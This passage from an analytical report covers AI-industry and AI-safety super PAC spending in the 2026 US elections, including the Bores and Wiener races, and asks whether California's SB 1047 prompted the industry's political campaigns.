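OpenAI is harder to classify because its president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, yet the company supported the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit bill. An executive's donations don't reliably show the company's position on any one bill.

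Andreessen Horowitz changed its position least. After the moratorium failed, the firm's policy staff were still explaining their slogan "Regulate use, not development" on an a16z podcast about its "Little Tech" agenda. Midha had made the same argument against SB 1047 in a 2024 a16z interview. Narrower state laws had removed the threat to open-weight models that worried Mozilla, but they could not satisfy the firm because they still regulated developers.

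### The supporters organise

SB 1047's supporters had relied mainly on letters, polls and well-known names, but by 2026 they also had super PACs. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future a few months after it appeared. Public First supports tighter regulation than its rival does, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

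Much of its money came from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit at the head of the network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million from Anthropic's staff, including Amodei. It also lists $500,000 under "University of California", but the tracker groups donors by employer, so this was probably a gift from one employee, not the university.

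Sledge reported that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition probably made less difference than it seems to, because the group could pay for other work with Anthropic's money and spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Citation Needed quotes critics who suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, because a large developer is paying for the campaign.

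By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at super PACs that attacked pro-regulation candidates, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Alex Bores lost his primary during those ten days.

### Alex Bores in New York

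Bores, a New York State Assembly member and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. The next month, Leading the Future named him its first target. In one of its early advertisements, it said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

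The network spent $8.2 million against Bores. According to Citation Needed's figures, this was nearly all of its spending against candidates in the 2026 elections, and the other $29 million went to supporting candidates.

Far more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the pro-safety total at $19 million. Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million of this by Citation Needed's count, and groups such as You Can Push Back and Dream NYC spent some of the rest. By early June, Transformer had also counted direct donations to Bores of $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and $57,500 from OpenAI's, while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the advertisements against him.

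Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39 percent. The result is weak evidence about the power of AI money. The side that spent more than twice as much lost, but Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The AI networks' spending may have hurt Bores by making him a target or helped him by making him famous, and nobody knows how he would have done without it.

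Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He told both companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, told Axios he took its silence as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat.

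The spending may have had a purpose beyond defeating Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs also spend money as "a signal to other politicians". A legislator in another state who saw $8 million go into one primary might decide not to write an AI bill. This effect would be hard to detect, because nobody keeps a record of bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

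### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Pelosi, who had attacked SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed his opponent, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan. Wiener won in November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

Scott Wiener's run for Congress gave opponents of SB 1047 a chance to punish him for writing the bill and deter other legislators, but Leading the Future did not target him. Transformer recorded no direct spending by AI super PACs on either side of the race. Public First Action instead gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a committee that supported Wiener. Most of this was a $3 million gift reported in October. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, thought it could exceed the entire budget of his rival Chan's campaign.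 By Citation Needed's October count, Abundant Future had spent $1.26 million for Wiener and $919,000 against Chan. Companies including Meta and OpenAI, or their executives, had also given Wiener's campaign a few thousand dollars each.

Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years, so he may well have won without Abundant Future. But his victory does show that writing SB 1047 did not stop him from winning in a city where many of the bill's opponents live and work. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, cautioned that a first-term member might have little power over AI legislation.

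### The November elections

By October both networks had become more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become, partly because of the data centres companies were building.

Leading the Future made one large exception, spending about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network finished the elections with just over $20 million. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

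Win rates would make the crypto and AI super PACs look more successful. The writer Molly White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their candidates won every race they were already expected to win, while most of the super PACs' money in competitive races backed losers. A network can gain goodwill by supporting a safe incumbent, but it cannot claim to have elected them. For example, the pro-industry super PACs spent $400,000 on Obernolte, whose draft bill offered them much of what they wanted on preemption. He won, and he had written the draft before most voters saw the advertisements.

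### Did SB 1047 cause the later campaigns?

The order of events rules out the simplest account, in which the industry organised because California and New York had regulated it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| May 2025 | The House passes the moratorium on state AI laws |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium |
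| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches, and Meta announces its California committee |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores as a target |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, and Hochul signs the RAISE Act |

Leading the Future predates both frontier-model laws. Its founders were reacting to bills that might pass and to state laws on other AI subjects, such as those Newsom signed in 2024 and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

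The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, explained the launch in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). They blamed "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". A patchwork implies many laws, so the loss of the moratorium eight weeks before the launch is a more likely trigger than SB 1047, a single bill that was vetoed. That loss left the industry facing state legislatures with no federal protection in sight.

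Kovacevich told Rogelberg that "absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he did not think any of this would necessarily have happened. His group opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so he had a motive to blame Anthropic. The dates also fit his theory poorly, because Anthropic did not endorse SB 53 until September 2025, after Leading the Future had launched. But Anthropic had opposed the moratorium in June, so its rivals could already see which side it was on.

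Rogelberg traced AI companies' involvement in elections to SB 1047. The best evidence for this is that Andreessen Horowitz and Conway fought the bill in 2024 and paid for the super PACs a year later, with the firm using the same argument throughout. Fighting the bill gave them practice working together and a victory to build on. The Washington Times, in a summary taken from Wikipedia, says that the heads of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI held talks before the network launched.

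However, these investors could have learned how to do this from Fairshake, a super PAC that claimed credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a crypto-sceptical Ohio senator, in November 2024. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and used one of its strategists. AI companies also had much more money by 2025, and more to lose from any law. In October 2026, the network added a committee to support candidates who favour data centres, which SB 1047 did not address. An industry growing this fast would probably have formed a super PAC without the bill. SB 1047 more likely influenced who founded it and what they argued.

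### Why enacted laws fit the theory better

The strict definition of policy feedback requires a law that opponents could weaken or repeal, so it could never apply to SB 1047, but it can apply to the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025. About half of Think Big's spending against the act's sponsor came after 4 June 2026, according to Transformer's running totals. The advertisements attacked the law by name, and the network wanted Congress to override it.

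When a law is in force, researchers can also compare what companies feared with what compliance cost them, and see whether a company's position changes once it starts paying to comply.

Even so, the sequence is incomplete. Leading the Future chose Bores as its target a month before Hochul signed the Act, so the law's operation cannot have started the campaign against him. New York's legislators made concessions to get the governor's signature, so those concessions were a result of ordinary lobbying over a bill. By December 2026 the opposition had not weakened either state's law. Executive Order 14365 came closest, since it was aimed at laws that had already been enacted.

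Some later political developments also favoured the laws. Public First raised tens of millions of dollars to defend state regulation, and Wiener took his experience with state regulation to Congress. The Illinois legislature passed its bill requiring audits in May 2026, while Leading the Future was spending heavily against Bores. Illinois was one of the four states where Leading the Future had said it would begin work.
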